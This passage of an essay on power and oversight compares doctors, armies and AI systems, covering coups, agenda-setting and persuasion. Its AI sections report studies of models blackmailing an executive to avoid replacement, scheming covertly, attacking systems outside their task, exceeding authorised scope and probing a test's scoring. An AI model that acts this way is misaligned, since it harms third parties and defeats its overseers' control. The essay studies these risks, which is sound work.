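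Money can also influence practising doctors. In 1997 Medicare merged the 210 regions it used for setting fees into 89, which raised fees in some places and lowered them in others. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, found that a 2 per cent rise in fees led doctors to provide about 3 per cent more care. Most of the response came in treatments that involve more choice, such as cataract surgery and colonoscopy, while dialysis and cancer procedures hardly changed.

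One would expect this pattern from doctors who care about both their patients and their income. The fee makes little difference when a patient clearly needs dialysis, but it can tip the decision when a reasonable doctor could go either way. Conscience may not be the only reason the use of dialysis stays steady, though, because a doctor who withheld it would soon have a very sick patient and would have to explain the decision.

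A profession may also teach bad standards. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014), 128 employees of a large international bank tossed coins in private and reported the results, and they could earn up to $200 by lying. Those first asked about their leisure time were honest on average, but those first asked about their job were not. Thinking about work had no such effect on people in other industries.

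*Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2019) reports that a later team ran the same experiment with 768 bankers in several parts of the world and found no effect. The team approached 27 financial institutions and only two agreed to take part, perhaps because those two were confident in their staff. So the original result may hold for some banks, but there is no good reason to think it holds for bankers in general.

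### Soldiers and the governments they could overthrow

A surgeon who wanted to rule would need the help of people with weapons, while an army already has weapons. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) describes the dilemma this creates for governments. Strengthening the army keeps its officers content and enables the government to defeat its enemies, but it may also make the army strong enough to overthrow the government.

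The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that civilians should let officers run their own profession, including its schools and promotions, and that officers should stay out of politics in return. He thought truly professional officers would want to stay out, because political quarrels divide an army and make it worse at fighting. Samuel Finer objected in 1962 that professional officers may come to see themselves as servants of the nation rather than of the government of the day. They may also clash with the government over promotions and equipment, or resent orders to suppress the government's domestic opponents.

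Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) relies less on officers' character. He treats civilians as the principal and the military as the agent, like a client and his lawyer. Officers are more likely to do what civilians want if civilians watch them closely, if they expect to be punished for disobeying, and if they already want much the same things as civilians. Feaver also argues that civilians have a right to be wrong, so a general who knows better should say so and then carry out the order.

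President Harry Truman used this kind of punishment in 1951, when he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur for publicly opposing his policy in the Korean War. MacArthur went home even though he commanded a huge army. Truman could punish him only because MacArthur's officers would not have followed him against the president. Monitoring and punishment work on one general if the rest of the army already accepts civilian rule, so Feaver's method depends on some of Huntington's values.

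Research on coups gives Huntington limited support. *Pitfalls of Professionalism?*, by Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster, used worldwide data on coup attempts from 1950 to 2004 and found that military academies significantly increased the risk, mainly in non-democracies. They suggest that academies give officers a common outlook and a network of people they trust, both useful to plotters. Turkey's academies taught cadets to defend the secular principles of Kemal Atatürk, and officers cited these principles to justify the coups of 1960, 1971 and 1980. After another attempt failed in July 2016, the government closed all the academies.

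American training of foreign officers, which is partly meant to teach respect for civilian control, may have a similar effect. Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, argue that it makes the military more powerful relative to the government. From 1970 to 2009, about 5 per cent of countries that received training had a military-backed coup attempt, compared with 2.7 per cent of those that did not (Fair Observer). Savage's *Europe is training military forces in weak states* reports that, after further statistical work, training was estimated to raise an average country's risk from 1 to 2 per cent a year. This doubling is uncertain because coups are rare and the United States may tend to train the armies of unstable countries.

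The content of the training also seems to matter. Scharpf and Savage (2025), in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, analysed 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas, where the United States trained Latin American soldiers. Courses on fighting insurgents at home increased soldiers' influence over politics, while courses on conventional war stabilised civilian control. This fits a modified version of Huntington's view, in which skill and team spirit make an army safer only if officers also learn that governing is not their job.

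The evidence for outside checks is mixed too. Some rulers divide their forces into rival units so that each can stop the others. Some studies find that this prevents coups, but *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster, 2015) cites one that found no effect on the number of attempts. Coup research tests Feaver's argument only indirectly, because he mainly studies everyday obedience in the United States, which has never had a military coup.

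Obedience can also be dangerous. In July 2021 President Kais Saied of Tunisia suspended parliament, and the army helped him shut it. *A Paradox of Professionalism*, which draws on interviews with Tunisian officers, argues that they had been kept out of politics for so long that refusing the order seemed too political. Saied had also won them over by advancing their interests. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, powerful and politicised armies most often stage their own coups, while weaker and apolitical armies tend to help carry out a president's coup.

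### Training an AI to hold values

Developers try to give an AI values by training it, much as a medical school tries to give them to a student. They start with a system that has learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, then reward the behaviour they want. In some ways they have more influence than a medical school, because they can repeat training that goes badly and test the same model in thousands of invented situations. But the AI has no career among colleagues whose respect it could lose, and developers cannot easily tell whether it has adopted the values or only learned when to display them. Every copy of a model also has the same defects, whereas honest doctors can report dishonest colleagues.

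Two of the leading AI companies publish the values they want their models to have. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has revised several times since 2024, sets out a chain of command. Rules that nobody may override come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, then from the businesses that build on its models, then from users. Under the late-2025 versions, a model must not have survival, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources as goals of its own. Models that work independently must also stay within an agreed scope.

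Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models reads more like an attempt to form a character. It mostly gives reasons instead of rules, in the hope that the model will come to share them. It still asks Claude to put human oversight of AI ahead of its other ethical values for now, because training is imperfect and a model might have bad values without anyone realising it. Claude may openly refuse a task it thinks wrong but may not lie or sabotage work to resist correction. This resembles Feaver's rule that civilians have a right to be wrong. The constitution also covers something like the Tunisian case, saying that Claude should refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

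Training of this kind reduced covert rule-breaking in tests that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in 2025 as *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The two organisations taught models a short set of principles against secretly breaking rules and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. The rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The trained models also became better at noticing that they were being tested, which explained some of the improvement.

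Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional office where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced the blackmail but did not end it. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the model few other options, and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

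More recent evidence comes from much more capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's protections against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs by tampering with software they relied on, without being asked, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures count completed attacks, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than less restraint.

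Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had published that requirement about a year earlier. Its testers caught the failure and its managers acted on it, so a check outside the model worked after training had not, but this depended on the model misbehaving where testers could see it.

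### Must an AI want to dominate?

LeCun argues that an AI would threaten people only if it wanted to dominate them, and that engineers need not give it that desire. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that leaving out the desire would not be enough. The agents broke into another company's systems without showing any interest in dominating people, and METR's investigation found that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. Similarly, Finer's officers may overthrow a government because they think the nation needs saving, without wanting power for its own sake.

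Engineers can also produce traits they did not intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. Afterwards it gave malicious answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, and in some of them it said that AI should enslave humans. The same training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. Nobody had trained the model to give these malicious answers, although giving them is far from trying to act on them.

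LeCun could reply that all this concerns large language models, which he does not expect to lead to human-like intelligence. He favours systems whose goals and limits engineers would build in directly. If that works, it might prevent traits from appearing by accident. Engineers would still have to choose the right goals, and concern for human welfare would not be enough by itself.

### A kind master

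The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people would still be unfree even if training succeeded in making a far more capable AI care about them. He draws on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, according to which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at its own discretion, whether or not it ever does. A dog with a kind owner may run wherever it likes, but only as long as the owner allows it. Sparrow thinks people living with a friendly superintelligence would be in the dog's position and would have good reason to keep their master pleased.

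Sparrow's argument applies to power as Emerson defined it, which exists even when nobody uses it. But he does not object to all power over people. Pettit accepts that a government may interfere in its citizens' lives if they can effectively contest its decisions, and Sparrow adds that the citizens' final check is the ability to overthrow it. The objection therefore does not apply to a surgeon's power over a patient, because the patient can refuse the operation and a court will uphold the refusal. It would apply to an AI that people could no longer resist, however well it behaved, but not to one they could still switch off or replace.

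One reply is that this standard is too strict. The Norwegian army could probably overthrow the Norwegian government, yet few people would call Norwegians slaves of their army. They are free partly because the army's officers have the right values, so good values in a stronger party seem to protect freedom. Sparrow could answer that an army is made up of thousands of citizens whose help the plotters of a coup would need, and many of them would refuse. A single AI, however, could change its mind without anyone else's agreement.

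Another reply is that an AI might be built so that it could not turn against people. Sparrow accepts that this would preserve their freedom, but doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He adds that permanently fixing its motives could lock in a mistaken idea of what people want. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

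Someone dying of a disease that only such an AI could cure might reasonably accept less freedom in exchange, and Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to the bargain. A well-meaning AI could also make the bargain less severe by helping people keep the skills and rival systems they would need to manage without it. Until people had those skills and systems, they would depend on the AI's goodwill for that help too.

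## Advice that sets the agenda and shapes wants

People can refuse only what somebody proposes to them. A patient can decline his surgeon's advice whatever her values are, without help from a rival surgeon, court or licensing board, so the right to refuse looks like the sturdiest of the seven safeguards. But if she never mentions that his valve surgery could safely wait another year, she has settled most of the question before she asks for his consent. Informed consent law requires her to describe the alternatives, but he can't easily tell whether she has left one out.

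### Three kinds of power

In the late 1950s the political scientist Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by counting whose proposals won in decisions about urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that powerful people don't need to win disputes they can prevent. They used the term "nondecision-making" for limiting decisions to "safe" issues, for example by influencing a community's values and procedures.

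Matthew Crenson later described a likely case in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. US Steel, which had founded Gary and dominated its economy, hardly campaigned on the issue. Local politicians apparently avoided it because they expected the company to object. A study that counted only votes would therefore have found no defeat for Gary's residents.

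Steven Lukes argues in *Power* (1974) that power can also shape what people want. He suggests that its "supreme exercise" is to give others the desires you want them to have. People may then accept their position because they can imagine no alternative or because it seems natural to them.

The surgeon who wants her patient in a drug trial could use any of these methods. She could win an open dispute by threatening to stop treating him. She could keep the question off the agenda by giving him the trial drug as if it were the usual treatment. Or she could convince him over several months that good patients take part in trials, until he asks to join. Emerson described a patient who talks himself into wanting this, but here the surgeon persuades him.

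Emerson's definition of power fits the open dispute best. In the other two cases the surgeon certainly has de facto authority, but she might have been unable to overcome a refusal. Lukes would say she used power in all three cases, provided joining is against the patient's interests. If their interests do not conflict, he would call it influence.

One objection is that this lets an observer find power anywhere by declaring that contented people do not know their own interests. The political scientist Nelson Polsby complained that no evidence about how people behave could refute such a claim. Lukes answers that people decide for themselves what their interests are, but must do so with some independence from the other party's power. The patient can apply this test by going home, reading about the trial's risks, talking to people who have no stake in it, and seeing whether he still wants to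 join.

### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, calculated what someone can gain just by writing the proposal. They studied officials, such as school superintendents, who draw up a budget that voters can only accept or reject.

Suppose a town council wants to spend £50 million on its hospital. The hospital's director wants £90 million, and only she can write a proposal. If the council refuses it, spending stays at £20 million. The council dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. Since £20 million is £30 million less than it wants, it will accept a budget up to £30 million more than it wants. The director proposes £80 million and the council approves it. If refusal had meant spending £45 million, the most she could have got is £55 million.

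| Spending if the council refuses | Most the council would accept | Result | Distance from what the council wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 45 | 55 | 55 | 5 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 |

In the last row, the council already spends more than it wants, so the director can get no increase and proposes nothing. In the other rows, she gains more when refusal would hurt the council more. Romer and Rosenthal describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Building the new bridge destroys the old one, so the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition. But voters will approve a more expensive bridge if the old one is falling down, so a department that also maintained the old bridge would have a reason to neglect it.

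Oregon's school budgets offered a way to test the theory. If voters rejected a budget, spending fell back to an amount based on what the district had spent in 1916, plus 6 per cent a year. In many districts that amount was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that those districts would spend more than similar districts with a generous fallback, and their later work on Oregon broadly supported this.

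They saw a problem with a reform that the US Congress was then considering, which would cut waste by making government programmes justify their budgets from zero every few years. If a majority could not bear to lose a programme, a fallback of zero funding might let the agency demand a larger budget.

A rule that an AI may do nothing without human approval could have the same problem. If an AI planned a country's food deliveries and nobody else could, rejecting its plan would mean empty shops, so people would approve almost any plan that kept the shops full. The rule would protect them better if last month's deliveries continued when they rejected a plan, at least until conditions changed too much for the old plan to work.

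Dependence makes this worse by lowering the council's fallback. Suppose the council could once have run the hospital fairly well without the director, so its fallback was 45. If the staff who knew how have since retired, the fallback may drop to 20. The budget she can get then rises from 55 to 80, even though she is no cleverer or more persuasive.

The council would do better if it could amend the proposal, because any member could then suggest 50 and win. But the right to amend is of little use to a council that can't draft a workable budget. The council could also refuse this year's budget to get a better offer next year, if the town could stand a year at 20. Romer and Rosenthal consider only a single vote, which leaves out this kind of bargaining.

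The council also has to know what would happen if it refused. If the true fallback is 45 but the director convinces the council that it is 20, the council will approve 80. That is 30 away from the 50 it wanted, while refusing would have left it only 5 away. An agenda-setter can leave people worse off than if they had refused, but only by deceiving them.

Looking back over ten years, the council would see that it had approved every budget. Bachrach and Baratz warn against inferring from such a record that the proposer has power, because a president whose bills all pass may be sending Congress only bills that it likes. But the director also tailors each proposal to what the council will accept, and she still gets far more than the council wanted to spend. If people approved every plan an AI proposed, they could not tell from the approvals alone whether the AI was serving them or itself.

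### Approving what one cannot judge

A decider who does not know which option is best for him is in an even weaker position than the council, which knew that it wanted 50. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study a principal who has the right to decide but may know less than his subordinate. They call de facto authority "real authority."

In their theory, the principal and the subordinate each put effort into learning about the options. If the principal learns which is best for him, he picks it. If only the subordinate knows, she recommends the option she likes best and he approves it, knowing it is her favourite. It is not ideal for him, but on average it is better than doing nothing, and an option he chose blindly might be disastrous.

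Suppose the best option is worth *B* to the principal and the subordinate's favourite is worth a share *α* of that on average. She knows the options with probability *e*, and he finds out for himself with probability *E*. Before the cost of finding out, he can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

He investigates until the extra cost of a little more effort equals the extra gain, (1 − *αe*)*B*. If the best option is worth 100 to him and investigating costs 50*E*², then *E* = 1 − *αe*. The table uses this rule but takes the subordinate's knowledge as given, which the full theory does not.

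| The subordinate | How often he finds out for himself | How often her judgement settles the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the options half the time; her favourite gives him 60% of the best | 70% | 15% |
| Always knows them; 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Always knows them; 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Always knows them; 60%, but finding out costs him ten times as much | 4% | 96% |

The principal is right to check less when his adviser knows more. After subtracting the cost of finding out, he gains 54.5 in the first row and 68 in the second. So de facto authority can pass to an able adviser even if he makes no mistake and she doesn't plot to get it. Aghion and Tirole add that it passes faster when he is overloaded or has to decide quickly. An AI that can write a hundred detailed proposals in a morning would put most managers in that position.

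The principal's approval makes sense only if he has some idea how closely the expert's aims match his. If he thought the options she favours would harm him on average, he would do better to refuse them all. People might not know how closely a far more capable AI's aims match their own.

Aghion and Tirole also ask whether a subordinate will volunteer information that makes it easier for the principal to check. If the principal knows nothing and the subordinate knows the options, she gets her favourite, but if he is well informed, he chooses his own, which may be worth less to her. A subordinate who always knows the options therefore does better by keeping the principal ignorant, unless his favourite would suit her equally well. Weber's officials kept secrets for much the same reason.

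The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much an adviser will reveal if nobody can verify her claims and lying carries no penalty. Suppose the right length of a treatment is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 days, and the doctor always wants 10 days more than is best for the patient. If he believed exact figures, she would add 10 to each, so a sensible patient ignores them. The most she can credibly tell him is whether the right length is above or below 30 days. He then chooses the middle of that range, 65 days or 15. If the right length is exactly 30, she wants 40, which is equally far from both. Below 30 she prefers 15 and above it she prefers 65, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted 25 extra days or more, he could learn nothing from what she said.

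Crawford and Sobel assume that the patient knows how biased his doctor is. A patient who trusted her completely would take 10 days too many every time.

### How far patients follow their doctors

Doctors influence what patients choose, even by their wording. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues described two treatments for lung cancer to patients, doctors and students. Of 100 people who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and 34 were alive after five years. Of 100 who had radiotherapy, all survived the treatment but only 22 were alive after five years. Radiotherapy was preferred by 18 per cent of participants when the researchers gave the figures as survivors and by 44 per cent when they gave the same figures as deaths, and the wording swayed doctors as easily as patients.

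Those choices were imaginary, but Scott Halpern and colleagues found something similar in 2013 among 132 seriously ill patients filling in real instructions for their end-of-life care. When the form had comfort care already ticked, 77 per cent of patients chose it, compared with 61 per cent when nothing was ticked and 43 per cent when life-extending care was ticked. Many of these patients apparently had no settled preference, so the person who designed the form partly decided for them.

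The choice of adviser can matter as much as the wording. In a survey published in 2000, 93 per cent of American urologists, who perform prostate surgery, preferred surgery for a common kind of early prostate cancer. Of the doctors who give radiotherapy, 72 per cent thought surgery and radiation were equally good. In a study of 257 men with early prostate cancer, published in 2017, Karen Scherr and colleagues found that the treatment a man received depended mainly on his urologist's recommendation, which had little to do with what the man had said he cared about.

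Other patients resist their doctors' advice. In 2010 Michael Fischer and colleagues found that American patients never collected 28 per cent of new electronic prescriptions, though some must have forgotten or been unable to pay. Steven Katz and colleagues surveyed women with early breast cancer in 2005. Among the white women, 27 per cent of those who said they had made the decision themselves had the whole breast removed, compared with 5 per cent of those who said the surgeon had decided. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but many women seem to have wanted and received more surgery than their surgeons would have chosen.

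Patients seem to follow their doctors most closely when they have no firm wishes. That limits a doctor's influence, because her patients form wishes about other things outside the clinic. An AI that people consult about their health, money, politics and friendships would have many more chances to influence the wishes they bring to each decision.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the other party was a person or an AI. They measured each persuader's effect by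 comparison with a conversation on a neutral topic.

The human persuaders had strong reasons to try, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. After losing, 43 of them returned for eight hours of practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
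|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for luck. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

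In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

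Lukes was torn about whether rational persuasion is a form of power, because it changes what people think, but they accept the reasons for themselves. Treating the persuasion in these conversations as ordinary argument rather than power requires that people respond to good reasons in particular, and they mostly did not. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was false.

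Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, who had volunteered for paid online studies. A family doctor whom a patient has trusted for years might do better than these experts. But an AI could also become a familiar adviser, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

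### Following wrong advice

Changing someone's opinion of a policy is different from getting them to act against their own judgement. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
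| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

In another 2023 study, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed a problem that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong and gave it to business consultants. Consultants working without AI solved it 84 per cent of the time, and those using GPT-4 solved it 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

Experience helped the radiologists, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This weakens the case for having AI give the advice and a human approve it, especially if fewer people learn to read scans without AI.

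### Do people discount advice?

Sceptics also have good evidence. In a typical experiment on advice, people estimate something, such as the date of a historical event, then hear someone else's estimate and may revise their own. They usually move only about a third of the way towards the advice, which is often too little. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave some doctors access to GPT-4 for diagnosing difficult cases. Those doctors scored 76 per cent, barely more than the 74 per cent scored by doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions.

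These results are compatible with Dratsch's if people discount advice mainly when they already have an opinion. In the experiments with dates, people gave their own estimate before they heard anyone else's, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch's study saw the suggestion along with the scan. Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's might therefore help keep them independent, and it would take little effort. But it works only for people who can form a judgement. For example, someone who has no idea how to plan a power grid has no estimate to record.

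Discounting advice also protects people less when the adviser repeats it. Suppose a council member wants 50, the adviser says 90, and he moves a third of the way, to about 63. If that becomes his own view and she repeats her advice, he moves to 72, then 78, and reaches 85 after five rounds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions drift back between conversations, so this example overstates the danger from an adviser he meets once a year, but it better describes one he consults every morning.

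Sceptics can add that people may consult several sources. This is the best protection against an adviser who leaves options out, because another adviser may mention them, though rival AI systems might all prefer to leave out the same ones. It helps less when an adviser has changed what a person wants, because that person no longer sees anything to ask about.

Studies of present AI systems suggest that they can out-argue experts in writing and that people often follow their mistaken advice. But a single conversation seldom changes people for long, and many professionals still ignore AI advice when they should follow it. None of these studies tracked people who relied on an AI for most of their decisions over several years.

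To find out whether an AI had shaped people's wants, researchers would need something like the test Lukes proposes, comparing its users with similar people who had made up their minds without it. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure persuasion because some of their participants had only a neutral conversation. If almost everyone used the same AI from childhood, no comparison group would exist unless a country had deliberately kept one. Researchers could more easily ask regular users to spend a month without the AI, but it might already have shaped their wants.
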